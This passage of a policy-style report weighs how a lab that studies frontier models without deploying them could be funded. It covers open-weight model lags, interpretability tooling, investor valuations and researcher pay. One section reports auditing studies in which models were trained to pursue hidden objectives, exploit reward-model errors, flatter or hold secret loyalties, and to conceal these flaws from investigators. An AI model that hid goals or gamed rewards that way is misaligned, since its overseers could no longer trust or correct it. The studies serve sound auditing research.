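The $2.4 billion for one model would also pay for 15 grants as large as Resolution's, or start 80 nonprofits of LawZero's size. Safety research probably doesn't have enough good teams to absorb that much at once, which makes a single expensive project more attractive. But many of these donors also compare causes. In July, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective charities, to $1 billion. If a good health charity can save a life for $5,000, which is close to the figures GiveWell uses, $2.4 billion would save 480,000 lives, provided charities could find that many people to help at that price. The lab's supporters would have to argue that examining a frontier model does more good than this. They might be right if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe even slightly, but nobody can measure that reduction in advance.

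Other donors may think the lab would make AI more dangerous. More than 1,100 researchers at leading AI labs have signed a petition asking the US government to help slow development, according to NDTV Profit, and some of them may soon be wealthy enough to be donors. People who want fewer frontier models may not want to pay for another one, even one that is never released. The lab would add to demand for chips, its researchers could take what they learned to commercial developers, and thieves might steal the weights. A supporter could answer that one more model changes little because other developers train frontier models every few months anyway, but commercial labs use the same excuse, and MIRI's donors in particular are unlikely to accept it.

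Anthropic's own fund is a poor prospect too. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the company keeps its safety and interpretability research in-house because it has "for-profit value" as well as public benefit. It suggests that the fund might instead make large donations to traditional nonprofits, pay particular groups of people directly, or help workers whom AI displaces. So the $70 billion that Anthropic has set aside is the philanthropic money least likely to go to a study-only lab, and the lab's best prospects are individuals who can still change their minds.

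A lab could have trouble even with a generous donor, as OpenAI did when Musk withheld his donations. Charities that relied on Sam Bankman-Fried lost their funder when FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told the Associated Press that effective altruists have since learned not to depend too heavily on any one funder. The lab would be safer if several donors each paid part of the $2.4 billion before it signed a contract for compute. A donor who pulled out during the training run would leave the lab with a partly trained model and a bill it couldn't pay.

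## The case for studying models that others have trained

A lab that studies models other companies have trained can start work as soon as somebody publishes the weights. The $2.4 billion plan to train and study one model includes $1.5 billion for the model's compute, which this lab would save. It would also avoid some donors' objection to adding another frontier model to the world.

An organisation that studied models trained by others would train few or none itself, so it would not quite be a study-only lab as this report has used the term. But a funder who mainly wants the knowledge may not need to pay for training. That depends on how good the published models are and whether companies keep publishing them.

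### How far open-weight models lag behind

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that since January the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed models, whose developers don't release the weights. The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score.

For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI took the open-weight model with the highest score so far. It found the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better, and counted the days since. To account for uncertainty in the scores, it recalculated them many times from random resamples of the test results. Epoch AI counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an older leader if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples.

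This is a lenient test. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to score higher outright, the lag grew to six months. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, which also suggests that four months is too low.

Epoch AI gives two more reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. Closed labs also don't release all of their best models, so a comparison like this would leave out GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved.

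There are several other estimates. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists newer comparisons for hacking and for reasoning about furniture assembly. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own hacking tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes an estimate based on the length of tasks that models can finish, using data from the research organisation METR.

| What the comparison measures | Lag | Source |
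|---|---|---|
| Many tests combined, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test | Epoch AI |
| Length of task that models can finish | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Hacking, GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Hacking, GLM-5.3 (October 2026) | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Furniture assembly (September 2026) | about 7 months | Epoch AI |

GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 come from the Chinese developer Z.ai. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for earlier open-weight models, so the gap in hacking may have narrowed. However, CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models" at hacking. A lag of four to seven months seems a fair working estimate.

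### What researchers have done with downloaded weights

Google DeepMind publishes a family of small open-weight models called Gemma, along with tools for interpreting them. For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 sparse autoencoders on three Gemma 2 models with about 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The autoencoders cover every layer of the two smaller models and a few layers of the largest.

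A sparse autoencoder starts with the list of numbers *x* that makes up a model's internal activity at one point. It computes a much longer list, *f* = σ(*Ax* + *b*), whose entries are the features, and then tries to rebuild the original activity as *x̂* = *Df* + *c*. Training adjusts *A*, *b*, *D* and *c* to make this sum as small as possible:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ × (number of non-zero entries in *f*)

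The first part is small when the rebuilt activity is accurate, and the second is small when few features are active. The researchers choose λ to set the balance between them. In Gemma Scope, the function σ sets every entry below a learned threshold to zero.

This work took more than 20% of the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, and the team stored about 20 pebibytes (some 22 million gigabytes) of model activity. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. If a modern chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $3 an hour, a fifth of GPT-3's training would take about 44,000 GPU-hours, or $130,000. This is only a rough guess at what the same work would cost today, and it excludes storage and salaries.

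Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) is a set of tools for studying every layer of all the Gemma 3 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. To build it, the company stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over 1 trillion parameters, nearly 40 times as many as the largest model has. Anyone can download the tools. Google DeepMind reports that researchers have used the first *Gemma Scope* to study why models make things up and to find secret information in a model.

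Most researchers cannot run very large models, even when the weights are free. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) note that just loading a model with 530 billion parameters takes a terabyte of GPU memory, spread over many chips. To address this, they built a shared service, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), with $9 million from the US National Science Foundation.

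A researcher writes an experiment on an ordinary computer, and the software turns it into a compact set of instructions. NDIF applies these to a copy of the model that is already running and sends back the results. In one demonstration, increasing the activity of three neurons in a small Llama model made it complete a sentence with the opposite meaning, such as "lie" instead of "truth". Many people can share one copy of a model, so none has to pay for their own.

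The largest model listed in NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* is Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, it would fit on six Nvidia H200 chips, or on eight with some memory to spare. At $3 an hour each, eight chips cost about $210,000 a year. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, its service is free for researchers with an American affiliation or collaborator.

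Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also surveyed 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that score below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%. Much stronger open-weight models were available for part of that time. For the researchers who studied these weaker models, access to the newest closed model was less of a problem than the engineering needed to work on any large model.

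### Small models with planted flaws

A researcher who finds something suspicious inside a model usually can't check whether their explanation of it is right. One solution is to plant a flaw in a model and ask people who don't know about it to find it.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, gave a hidden objective to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. Developers train chatbots with a reward model, a second AI that scores the chatbot's answers. The researchers made up 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe with chocolate in it, even where chocolate doesn't belong. They taught Claude about all 52 through AI-written documents, then trained it to exploit 47. The trained model also exploited the other five, so it had apparently learned to do whatever it believed reward models would score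 highly. The researchers also trained it not to admit this.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained, and three of them found the hidden objective. On the fastest team, one researcher found it in 90 minutes, using sparse autoencoder features to locate the documents about reward models in the training data.

Marks and colleagues later found the same documents just as well with an ordinary search of the training data for text about unintended AI behaviour. Interpretability did better when they started from a strange answer, such as a recipe for a chocolate omelette. Searching the training data for chocolate omelettes turns up recipes, but some of the features active while the model writes its recipe are about reward-model errors. The researchers switched these features on and off and showed that they caused the model to add chocolate.

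The only team that failed had no access to the training data, which people who download an open-weight model usually don't have either. But there were only four teams, and some also had restricted access to the model itself, so the experiment doesn't show how much the missing data mattered. The task was also easier than a real audit, because a small set of documents explained the whole flaw.

Researchers can repeat this kind of experiment on open-weight models at very little cost. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 flaws, including flattery and secret loyalty to a country, in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. They used two ways of planting each flaw and two ways of training the model to hide it, and published all 56 resulting models.

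Training a flaw into a model by example took 6,000 conversations. If each is about 2,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), a single pass through them takes about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about $10 of chip time on the assumptions used for Gemma Scope. Even if the real process were a hundred times less efficient, it would cost about $1,000.

An AI investigator then tried to identify each flaw. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which had another model write many different text openings for the flawed model to continue, raised this to 58%. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit, and changing the model's internal activity to make it more honest cut the success rate to 22.3%. These results weaken the case for microscope AI, at least with current tools. They still support working with open weights, because ordinary chat services usually don't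 allow raw text completion.

Planted flaws have their own problems. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested whether 13 of the AuditBench models behaved as described. A model passed if it showed its flaw on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the unmodified model did. Only seven passed. A flaw that a model picks up by accident during training may also be much harder to find than one planted on purpose.

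### Access to closed models

Some closed labs let outsiders test their models before or after release. One of these testers, AISI, reported that two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. An outsider with access only to open-weight models could not have studied those jumps at the time.

But these tests mostly measure behaviour. Commercial services let users send text and read the reply, but not see or change the computation in between. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues designed their software partly as a standard for deeper access. A closed lab could run outside researchers' experiments on its own computers and return the results without releasing the weights. It would have to limit how much of a model's internal activity it returned, because someone with enough of that data could probably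 copy parts of the model.

Researchers can also lose access to a model they are studying. According to Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*, the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to block non-Americans from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic found it too complicated to screen users and took both models offline. OpenAI then agreed to let the government approve every customer for GPT-5.6. A European institute studying Fable 5 would have lost access partway through, but it could have kept using a model it had already downloaded.

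### Narrow scientific models

For scientific discovery, specialised models may be more useful to study than the newest general model. AlphaZero's chess concepts and Goodfire's Alzheimer's finding both came from specialised models.

Such models are cheap compared with frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that training the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model took 4.3 × 10²³ operations, which would cost about $900,000 on the assumptions above. A DNA or protein model of similar size might cost more or less, depending on the amount of data. Collecting the data can be harder than training the model, as the Alzheimer's study's small sample of 81 people suggests.

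Google DeepMind also gives the example of C2S-Scale, a 27-billion-parameter model that helped researchers find a possible new way to treat cancer. They found it by running the model rather than by examining its internals. Google DeepMind hasn't trained Gemma Scope 2 on C2S-Scale, but thinks similar tools might explain how such a model works. A lab that tried to explain such a model would spend its money on interpretability and laboratory tests instead of a training run.

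The drawback is that researchers can learn almost nothing about the dangers of general models from narrow ones. A DNA model doesn't lie to its users or try to get around its restrictions. A lab that studied only scientific models would be close to a medical research institute, and safety donors would have less reason to fund it.

### What outsiders do not get

Researchers who work on other people's models lack several things that the developer has:

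- **The training data.** Mozilla looked at 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its data. Without the data, researchers can see that a model has learned something, but often can't find out where it came from. The Olmo models from the Allen Institute for AI are an exception.
- **Earlier versions from the training run.** Researchers need these to see when an ability or a bad habit appeared. Hubinger's checks during training are also impossible once somebody else has finished the model.
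- **Control over the training.** Outsiders can train a downloaded model further, but they can't go back and change one thing about how the developer made it. They can run that kind of experiment on small models, where the effect may be different.
- **The newest abilities.** On Mozilla's estimate, closed models can finish tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open-weight models can.

Olmo solves most of the problem for researchers who can use a 32-billion-parameter model. Nothing comparable exists at the frontier.

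### Why companies publish their weights

Open-weight models reach researchers for free because publishing them serves some company's business interests. The Hindustan Times editorial *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* argues that Meta's Llama models hurt rivals with closed models without harming Meta's advertising business. Nvidia favors open models because many small developers need more chips in more places than a few large labs do.

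Companies' business reasons for releasing open models can change. By the summer of 2026, Meta had stepped back from open models, according to Dawn. Mozilla reported in September that a major American lab had returned to them. Most of the strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese companies, and US officials reportedly considered banning American companies from using them. Anthropic's chief executive opposed such a ban in *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026) and called open-weight models "a public good" as long as they don't have dangerous capabilities. According to Mozilla, Washington decided against a ban.

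The exception Amodei makes could soon matter. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks on Firefox, at about $1,000 each, from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Dawn that if models like Mythos are considered risky, China won't want them open either. If companies stopped publishing their models, researchers would keep the ones they had, but the lag would grow by a month every month.

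The supply of open-weight models also depends to some extent on closed models. Some developers use distillation to copy what a more expensive model can do. OpenAI has accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of doing this with its models, and Anthropic has made similar accusations against Chinese firms. If they are right, some of the best open-weight models are good partly because OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their own. A lab that studied only open weights would then depend on the deployment of closed models as well.

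### What it would cost

Suppose a lab rents 1,000 chips all year at $3 an hour, which costs $26 million. Kimi K3, with its 2.8 trillion parameters, would take up perhaps 32 of them at one byte per parameter, so there would be plenty left for training interpretability tools. With staff at $1 million each, as before, three years of work would cost:

| Plan | Compute | Staff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
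| Train one frontier model and study it, 300 people | $1.5 billion | $900 million | $2.4 billion |
| Study open-weight models, 300 people | $79 million | $900 million | $979 million |
| Study open-weight models, 50 people | $79 million | $150 million | $229 million |

The first row leaves out the compute for studying the model, so the difference is a little larger. The smallest plan costs less than a tenth as much as training a model, and about as much as donors probably give to AI safety in a year. Coefficient Giving's $160 million for Resolution would pay for about two years of the smallest plan.

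A lab could also train its own model slightly behind the frontier, which would give it the data, intermediate versions and control that outsiders lack. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot AI used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, which came out in January 2026 and scored 148 on Epoch AI's index. GPT-5, which OpenAI released almost six months earlier, scored 150 and took about eleven times as much compute, though Epoch AI calls that figure speculative. On the same assumptions as before, the final training run for Kimi K2.5 would cost about $12 million.

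This is far less than the roughly $170 million that the first final run would cost in the earlier plan to stay a year behind the frontier. But few labs have engineers as good as Moonshot's, and a new lab would probably waste a lot of compute on its first attempts. If Moonshot relied on distillation, a study-only lab might also have to train on a deployed model's outputs to get the same result. Even at ten times the price, the final run would cost about a quarter of the $500 million frontier run.

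### When the lag matters

A lag of four to seven months hardly matters for research on how large models store knowledge, because that research takes longer. Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025 and Gemma Scope 2, a set of tools for studying it, nine months later. By the time researchers have good tools for a model, it is no longer new, whoever trained it. The lag matters even less for research on planted flaws and narrow scientific models.

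Missing training data is a bigger problem for researchers who want to know why a model behaves as it does. A two-year-old fully open model may be more useful to them than the latest release from Z.ai or Moonshot.

The lag matters most when researchers are trying to warn of new dangers. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, two months after the jump in hacking ability that AISI saw in closed models, but only matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February. Researchers who studied it would have learned little about the new danger, while companies were already selling more capable models. By October, GLM-5.3 was about where the closed models had been in March or April. A government that wants to know what the next generation of models can do before criminals get them needs people who can examine closed models early. AISI already does some of this without training any frontier models, but it can only test what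 the companies agree to show it.

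## What investors would pay for if the model could never be deployed

Studying open-weight models is cheap, but a lab that wants its own frontier model needs at least $2.4 billion. Private investors have put more money into AI labs with nothing to sell than donors or governments have. Of the 29 neolabs that raised $23 billion in two years (a count Singh takes from The Economist), at least 19 had no commercial offering, and only just over half had published any code.

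Other counts are higher because people disagree about what a neolab is. *The Rise of the NeoLab*, by the venture firm Radical Ventures, counts more than 40 that raised $40 billion in three years. Another venture firm, Leonis Capital, finds 119 with $94.3 billion in funding since 2024, but it includes robotics and AI for science. Its report appears in Chinese in 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026). The Economist's list and Leonis's both average about $0.8 billion per lab, but the funding is uneven. Etzioni's *The Virgin Unicorns* lists twelve labs that had together raised about $30 billion without putting a product on general sale, and Jeff Bezos's Project Prometheus had more than half of the money.

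All of these labs are free to sell whatever they build. Their backers have several reasons to invest, and a binding promise never to deploy would affect each differently.

### A share of a future product

Most investors are buying a share of whatever the lab eventually sells. Etzioni thinks they hope to find the next OpenAI, which had no consumer product for seven years and then took about three to reach more than $10 billion in revenue. Venture firms mostly avoided slow scientific research in the 2010s, but Leonis says this bet appeals to them because a breakthrough in a general-purpose model can bring in paying customers within months, while a company that develops hardware may need many years.

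A study-only lab would give up that speed. It could still sell discoveries, but a drug would take just as long to reach patients even if the idea came from a frontier model. Its investors would take on the research risk of an AI lab and wait as long for returns as investors in a drug company.

Thinking Machines Lab shows how quickly a lab without a product can develop one. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded it in 2025 and raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation before it had released anything. One investor called her presentation "the most absurd pitch meeting" because she could not answer questions about what she was building. The company has since launched Tinker, a tool for adapting AI models, and Inkling, its own model with 975 billion parameters. *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, reports that Inkling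 ranked thirteenth among roughly a hundred models when it came out. FutureSearch thinks Thinking Machines may become a great business without ever having a frontier model. Investors would be happy with that outcome, but a study-only lab could not offer it.

Other neolabs plan to sell something too. When Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raised its first $1 billion, its chief executive said it would eventually move into products. Reflection AI, another lab on Etzioni's list, released its first model in October 2026.

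A lab might be able to replace some of the lost product revenue by licensing a better way to train models. Flapping Airplanes, which wants to train models with much less data and computing power, raised $180 million in January 2026 and later another $1 billion. Ámbito's *Neolabs* points out that a method that cut costs substantially could become an important input for companies already operating at large scale. A study-only lab could sell such a method without letting anyone use its models. But its customers would be other developers, who would use the savings to train and deploy more. A safety-minded lab might not want to help them do that.

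Some governments also invest in neolabs. The British government's Sovereign AI fund owns part of Ineffable Intelligence, the lab of former DeepMind researcher David Silver. Radical Ventures says that geopolitical urgency has freed up a lot of public and strategic money, especially for firms that can support a country's technological independence. A model that nobody may use would do little for that independence, so a promise never to deploy would probably put off these investors too.

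### Resale of the company or its researchers

Investors can also make money if a larger company buys the lab or hires its team. Leonis found that investors often price a neolab as if they were bidding at an auction for researchers who have left a big company. AMI Labs had 12 employees when investors valued it at $3.5 billion, or about $290 million each. That looks less strange given that Meta reportedly offered a single researcher $250 million over four years, as Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* notes. According to Globes' *בלי מוצר ובלי הכנסות*, many funds use a first round of $100 million or $200 million to lock in a small team before OpenAI, Google or Meta can hire them.

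A promise not to deploy would preserve most of the staff's value to an acquirer, because it wouldn't restrict where they work next. In 2024 Microsoft hired the team of Inflection AI, which had raised $1.5 billion, and licensed its technology. A lab that had promised only to study its models couldn't license them in such a deal, but a buyer that mainly wanted the people might not mind.

However, investors can't rely on being paid for the team. In October 2025 one founder of Thinking Machines left for Meta, and two more went to OpenAI the following January. When a company hires researchers one at a time, the investors who funded their work get nothing. Large technology companies have spent billions on deals that take a start-up's best staff without buying the start-up, and its investors may get some of that money. But the chance to profit from a lab falling apart is a poor reason to fund several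 years of study.

Investors may also hope to sell their shares to a more enthusiastic buyer. Leonis found that the popularity of one funding round can itself justify a higher price in the next. The Economist's *Tech giants, investor spending on AI verging on unhinged* calls pricing AI start-ups this way "vibe valuing". It could work for a study-only lab for a round or two, but each buyer would have to believe that the next one won't worry much about the lack of a product.

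### Orders for chips and cloud services

Suppliers' reason to invest depends least on deployment. Nvidia had invested in nine of the twelve labs on Etzioni's list and, as with SSI, can get back part of each investment in chip sales. Semafor's *Nvidia’s frothy bet on Safe Superintelligence* argues that even if SSI never earned anything, somebody else would want its computer. SpaceXAI and Meta have already leased out capacity they didn't need. Cloud companies invest for similar reasons. Google has invested in Ineffable Intelligence, which will run one of the largest clusters of Nvidia's new chips on Google's cloud, and in Discovery Loop, which the former Google chief scientist Jeff Dean founded in August 2026.

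This kind of investment is now normal. S&P Global's *Generative AI funding* (2026) reports that technology vendors were investing in AI start-ups on an unprecedented scale in early 2024, and that the trend has since intensified.

But a lab without customers would order far fewer chips. In March 2026, Thinking Machines agreed to use at least a gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, and Nvidia made what it called a "significant investment" in the company. If each chip takes 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, as assumed earlier for a public facility, a gigawatt runs about 670,000 chips, which would cost about $17.5 billion a year to rent at $3 an hour each. The study-only lab that trains one model needs a one-time $1.5 billion of research compute, less than a tenth of that yearly cost.

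Axios' *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines will use the Nvidia systems to train its models and to run products that users can customize. If the products sell, the company will need more chips every year. Largely for this reason, a supplier with limited money to invest would prefer a lab with products, though it might still take a small stake in one without them.

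### An early look at the research

Nvidia invested in SSI after a private look at its research, and plans to use SSI's ideas in its own computing systems. Nvidia's deal with Thinking Machines also includes joint work on systems for training and running models. A chip maker has to choose a design years before the chip goes on sale, so it benefits from knowing early what future models will need.

A study-only lab could offer this too, at least for training. It would know much less than a commercial lab about running models for millions of users, which matters more and more to chip makers. It would also have to keep its findings private for a while, because a backer gains nothing from findings that everyone else can read the same week. If the backer were an AI developer, it might use the findings to build more capable models, and donors who had paid for safety research would have good reason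 to object.

Google's support for DeepMind is the best example of a company paying for research without requiring outside sales. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and covered its losses for years. Before the neolabs, the most ambitious AI research mostly happened in universities and in corporate laboratories like DeepMind, according to Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors*. A parent company also avoids the problem Arrow described, because it owns every discovery and doesn't have to agree on a price for each one before seeing it.

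Google could be patient with DeepMind because it had many products that might use what DeepMind learned. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, and the combined group now builds Gemini, which Google sells. If Google had promised in 2014 never to deploy DeepMind's models, it could still have used some of the research, such as new training methods, but it could not have used the group to compete with OpenAI. Perhaps it would have paid for a smaller DeepMind on those terms, but probably not for frontier training runs.

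### Working out the price

A simple formula shows how much the promise could cost investors:

*V* = *p* × *X* × *s* ÷ (1 + *r*)ᵗ

Here *V* is what the company is worth today, *p* is the chance that it succeeds, *X* is what it will be worth if it succeeds, and *s* is the share of the company that today's owners will still hold by then. Investors want a return of *r* a year for *t* years.

SSI's valuation was $32 billion in April 2025. Suppose investors wanted 30% a year for six years and SSI would never sell any more shares, so *s* is 1. Their money would have to multiply by 4.83, making the required expected payoff about $154 billion. If success means a company worth $2 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value when its shares began trading, a 7.7% chance of success would justify the price.

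Other people's figures for the waiting time and the chance of success are similar. FutureSearch's median forecast is that SSI will have its first frontier model in April 2031, six years after that funding round, with a range of 2027 to 2039. Etzioni assumes that one of his twelve labs will succeed and the rest will return nothing, an average chance of 8.3% each. He uses a stricter target, a tenfold return, and concludes that the winner would have to be worth about $1.3 trillion to justify the twelve labs' combined valuation of $127 billion.

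The least realistic assumption is that SSI will never sell more shares. It has already sold shares to Nvidia, and FutureSearch expects SSI to have raised $12.5 billion by the end of 2028, compared with about $8 billion now. If SSI sells 15% of itself in each of three later rounds, the April 2025 owners will keep 61% of the company. SSI would then need a 12.6% chance of reaching a $2 trillion valuation to justify the price they paid.

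If SSI had promised never to deploy its models and could only become a discovery business worth $50 billion, with the same 7.7% chance of success, it would be worth $0.8 billion. That is a fortieth of the original price, because $50 billion is a fortieth of $2 trillion. The ratio holds for any required return and waiting time, as long as these are the same for both versions of the company and both sell the same proportion of their shares in later funding rounds.

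The two versions would probably differ in other ways too. The table shows what the discovery business would be worth if one assumption changed and the others stayed the same:

| Assumption for the discovery business | Value today |
|---|---|
| 7.7% chance of $50 billion in six years, 30% return, no later funding rounds | $0.8 billion |
| 30% chance of success | $3.1 billion |
| Success is worth $150 billion | $2.4 billion |
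| Success takes ten years | $0.3 billion |
| Investors accept a 15% return | $1.7 billion |
| Later funding rounds leave today's owners with 61% | $0.5 billion |

The lab also has to spend $2.4 billion before it can discover anything. In the first row, investors who paid the full amount in return for every share would own a company worth $0.8 billion. Lowering the share price wouldn't help, because they would already own the whole company.

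A supporter would probably dispute the assumed chance of success first. A valuable drug or material seems much easier to achieve than superintelligence, so there is no strong reason to give both the same odds. At $50 billion, the lab would need a chance of about 23% to be worth what it costs. Investors have put billions of dollars into Isomorphic Labs, so they think some AI companies can make valuable discoveries. But Isomorphic runs its models on its customers' drug targets, which a study-only lab could not do. A study-only lab would also have to compete for discoveries with commercial developers, who can run better models on the same scientific problems every year.

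The $50 billion may be too generous. Etzioni cites a study of 319 biotech companies that went public between 1997 and 2016. More than half failed, but the group as a whole created over $100 billion in net value for shareholders, an average of about $0.3 billion per company.

A 30% required return is arguably too high, because the 7.7% chance of success already accounts for the risk of failure. Someone who invested partly to support the research might accept 8%, which would make the lab worth about $2.4 billion with the other assumptions unchanged. Such an investor would be very unusual, since they would be accepting a 92% chance of losing everything for about the same expected return as an ordinary share portfolio.

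### Paying in stages

Etzioni notes that biotech investors usually release money in stages, as a drug passes particular scientific tests, whereas neolabs usually get one large sum based on the founders' careers. A study-only lab that made its money from discoveries would do better to raise funding in stages, as biotech companies do.

Suppose the lab first spends $200 million, about the cost of the smallest plan in the previous section, on studying open-weight and small scientific models. Investors treat this work as a test and pay the other $2.2 billion only if it goes well. If one lab in four passes, and the test never rejects a lab that would have succeeded, a lab that passes has a 31% chance of building the $50 billion business and is worth $3.2 billion. Investors gain $1 billion by funding a lab that passes, but only a quarter of labs do, so they gain $250 million on average for the $200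 million they risked at the start.

On these assumptions, a bad investment becomes a slightly good one, even though the payoff and the overall chance of getting it haven't changed. The improvement comes from not paying for the frontier run in the three cases out of four where the early work fails. It depends entirely on a cheap test that predicts well, and nobody has shown that one exists. Drug companies have laboratory tests, trial phases and regulators, which Leonis points out give investors a clear basis for setting a new price at each round. A finding from a small DNA model may be a poor guide to what researchers could learn from a frontier one.

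### Splitting the bill with a chip maker and donors

A chip maker could afford to pay more than other investors for the same shares. If Nvidia supplied the chips behind the lab's $1.5 billion of compute and kept 75% as profit, the margin used earlier for its SSI investment, it would earn at most $1.1 billion. The real figure would be lower because part of the money would go to the cloud company that runs the chips. This profit plus shares worth $0.8 billion comes to $1.9 billion, about $0.5 billion less than the lab's costs. Donors could cover the rest with three grants the size of Resolution's.

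If Nvidia could have sold the same chips to another customer, it would gain no extra profit from the lab, and donors would have to cover $1.6 billion, or two-thirds of the total. Donors who paid that much could reasonably ask to own the discoveries, which would leave investors with nothing to buy.

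## Whether researchers would join without equity upside or a product

Frontier researchers usually get most of their pay as shares in their employer, and a study-only lab's shares would be worth little. The $2.4 billion plan to train one model and study it for three years is based on 300 staff at $1 million each per year, which may be too little to attract the people who know how to train the model.

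### Salaries and shares

OpenAI's British subsidiary has to publish its accounts, which give the clearest picture of pay at a frontier lab. Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, puts its staff costs at £258 million for an average of 110 people. Világgazdaság's *Brutális összegeket fizet az OpenAI Londonban* (2026) breaks this down into £87.4 million in wages, £167.8 million in share awards and a small amount for pensions and other benefits. According to Infobae's *cuánto gana un empleado de OpenAI en Reino Unido* (2026), that is about $1.06 million in salary and $2 million in shares per person. The average package more than doubled from about $1.47 million the year before.

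The office's researchers probably earn more than the average, because it also employs people in sales, marketing and government affairs, who probably earn much less. But Dagens PS's *OpenAI-anställda får 30 miljoner var* explains that the share figure is the cost OpenAI recorded in its accounts, not money that anybody received, and that staff can in practice sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale to investors.

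Figures for other groups come from press reports and are less reliable. *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能* (钟, 2026) reports that senior researchers at Google DeepMind generally earn between $500,000 and $2 million a year. Xataka's *OpenAI ha tenido que hacer públicos sus salarios de Reino Unido* reports that a few top researchers earn more than $10 million. In China, 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* reports that ordinary model researchers earn 2 to 3 million yuan (roughly $300,000 to $400,000) and a handful of people at each company earn over 100 million yuan.

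University pay is far lower. The US National Institutes of Health sets a base wage of $61,008 for a new postdoctoral researcher, according to The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine. A $2 million package is about 33 times that. Safety nonprofits presumably pay something in between. LawZero started with nearly $30 million and 15 researchers, so paying each of them $2 million a year would have used up all its money in the first year.

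### Meta's offers in 2025

이's *저커버그가 직접 뛰었다… 애플·오픈AI 핵심인재 끌어모은 메타* describes how Meta recruited for a new superintelligence lab. In June 2025, Mark Zuckerberg began contacting researchers himself. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired its co-founder Alexandr Wang to run the lab. By the end of the month, news had broken that eight OpenAI researchers were leaving for Meta.

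Sam Altman claimed that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million and even more than that in yearly pay. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed that Meta was making such offers and called them cheap compared with the value the researchers create. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the figure combined several kinds of pay (宁明亮Seerning, 2026, *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*). Lucas Beyer, whom Meta hired from OpenAI, said he hadn't received one either. All four accounts could be roughly true if Meta offered a few people packages worth $100 million over several years, mostly in shares.

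In one of the largest reported deals, Meta reportedly offered Ruoming Pang, who led Apple's team for large AI models, more than $200 million over several years, and he took the job. His team had only 50 to 60 people, and several colleagues followed him to Meta.

Few people have the experience Meta was paying for. Aaron Sines, who runs AI recruitment at a specialist agency, told 이 that only 1,000 to 2,000 people in the world can build and deploy a large general-purpose model. A Chinese recruiter told 智能涌现 that about 200 people in China could lead a large training run. Much of what these people know is which experiments failed, and research papers rarely include that.

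宁明亮Seerning argues that companies decide what to offer a researcher by asking how much they would lose if a rival hired that person instead. If so, a study-only lab would usually lose a bidding war, even with plenty of money. Meta has an advertising business and a position in AI to defend, while a study-only lab would be paying only for the research. By the same argument, pay should fall if the big companies cut their spending on AI. That would make hiring easier for a study-only lab, though donors who hold AI shares would have less to give it.

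OpenAI responded by revising its pay. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, told staff it felt as if someone had broken into their home and stolen something. Xataka attributes the jump in London pay to this competition, so any lab hiring now faces higher pay levels than it would have in 2024, even if it does not want to compete with Meta.

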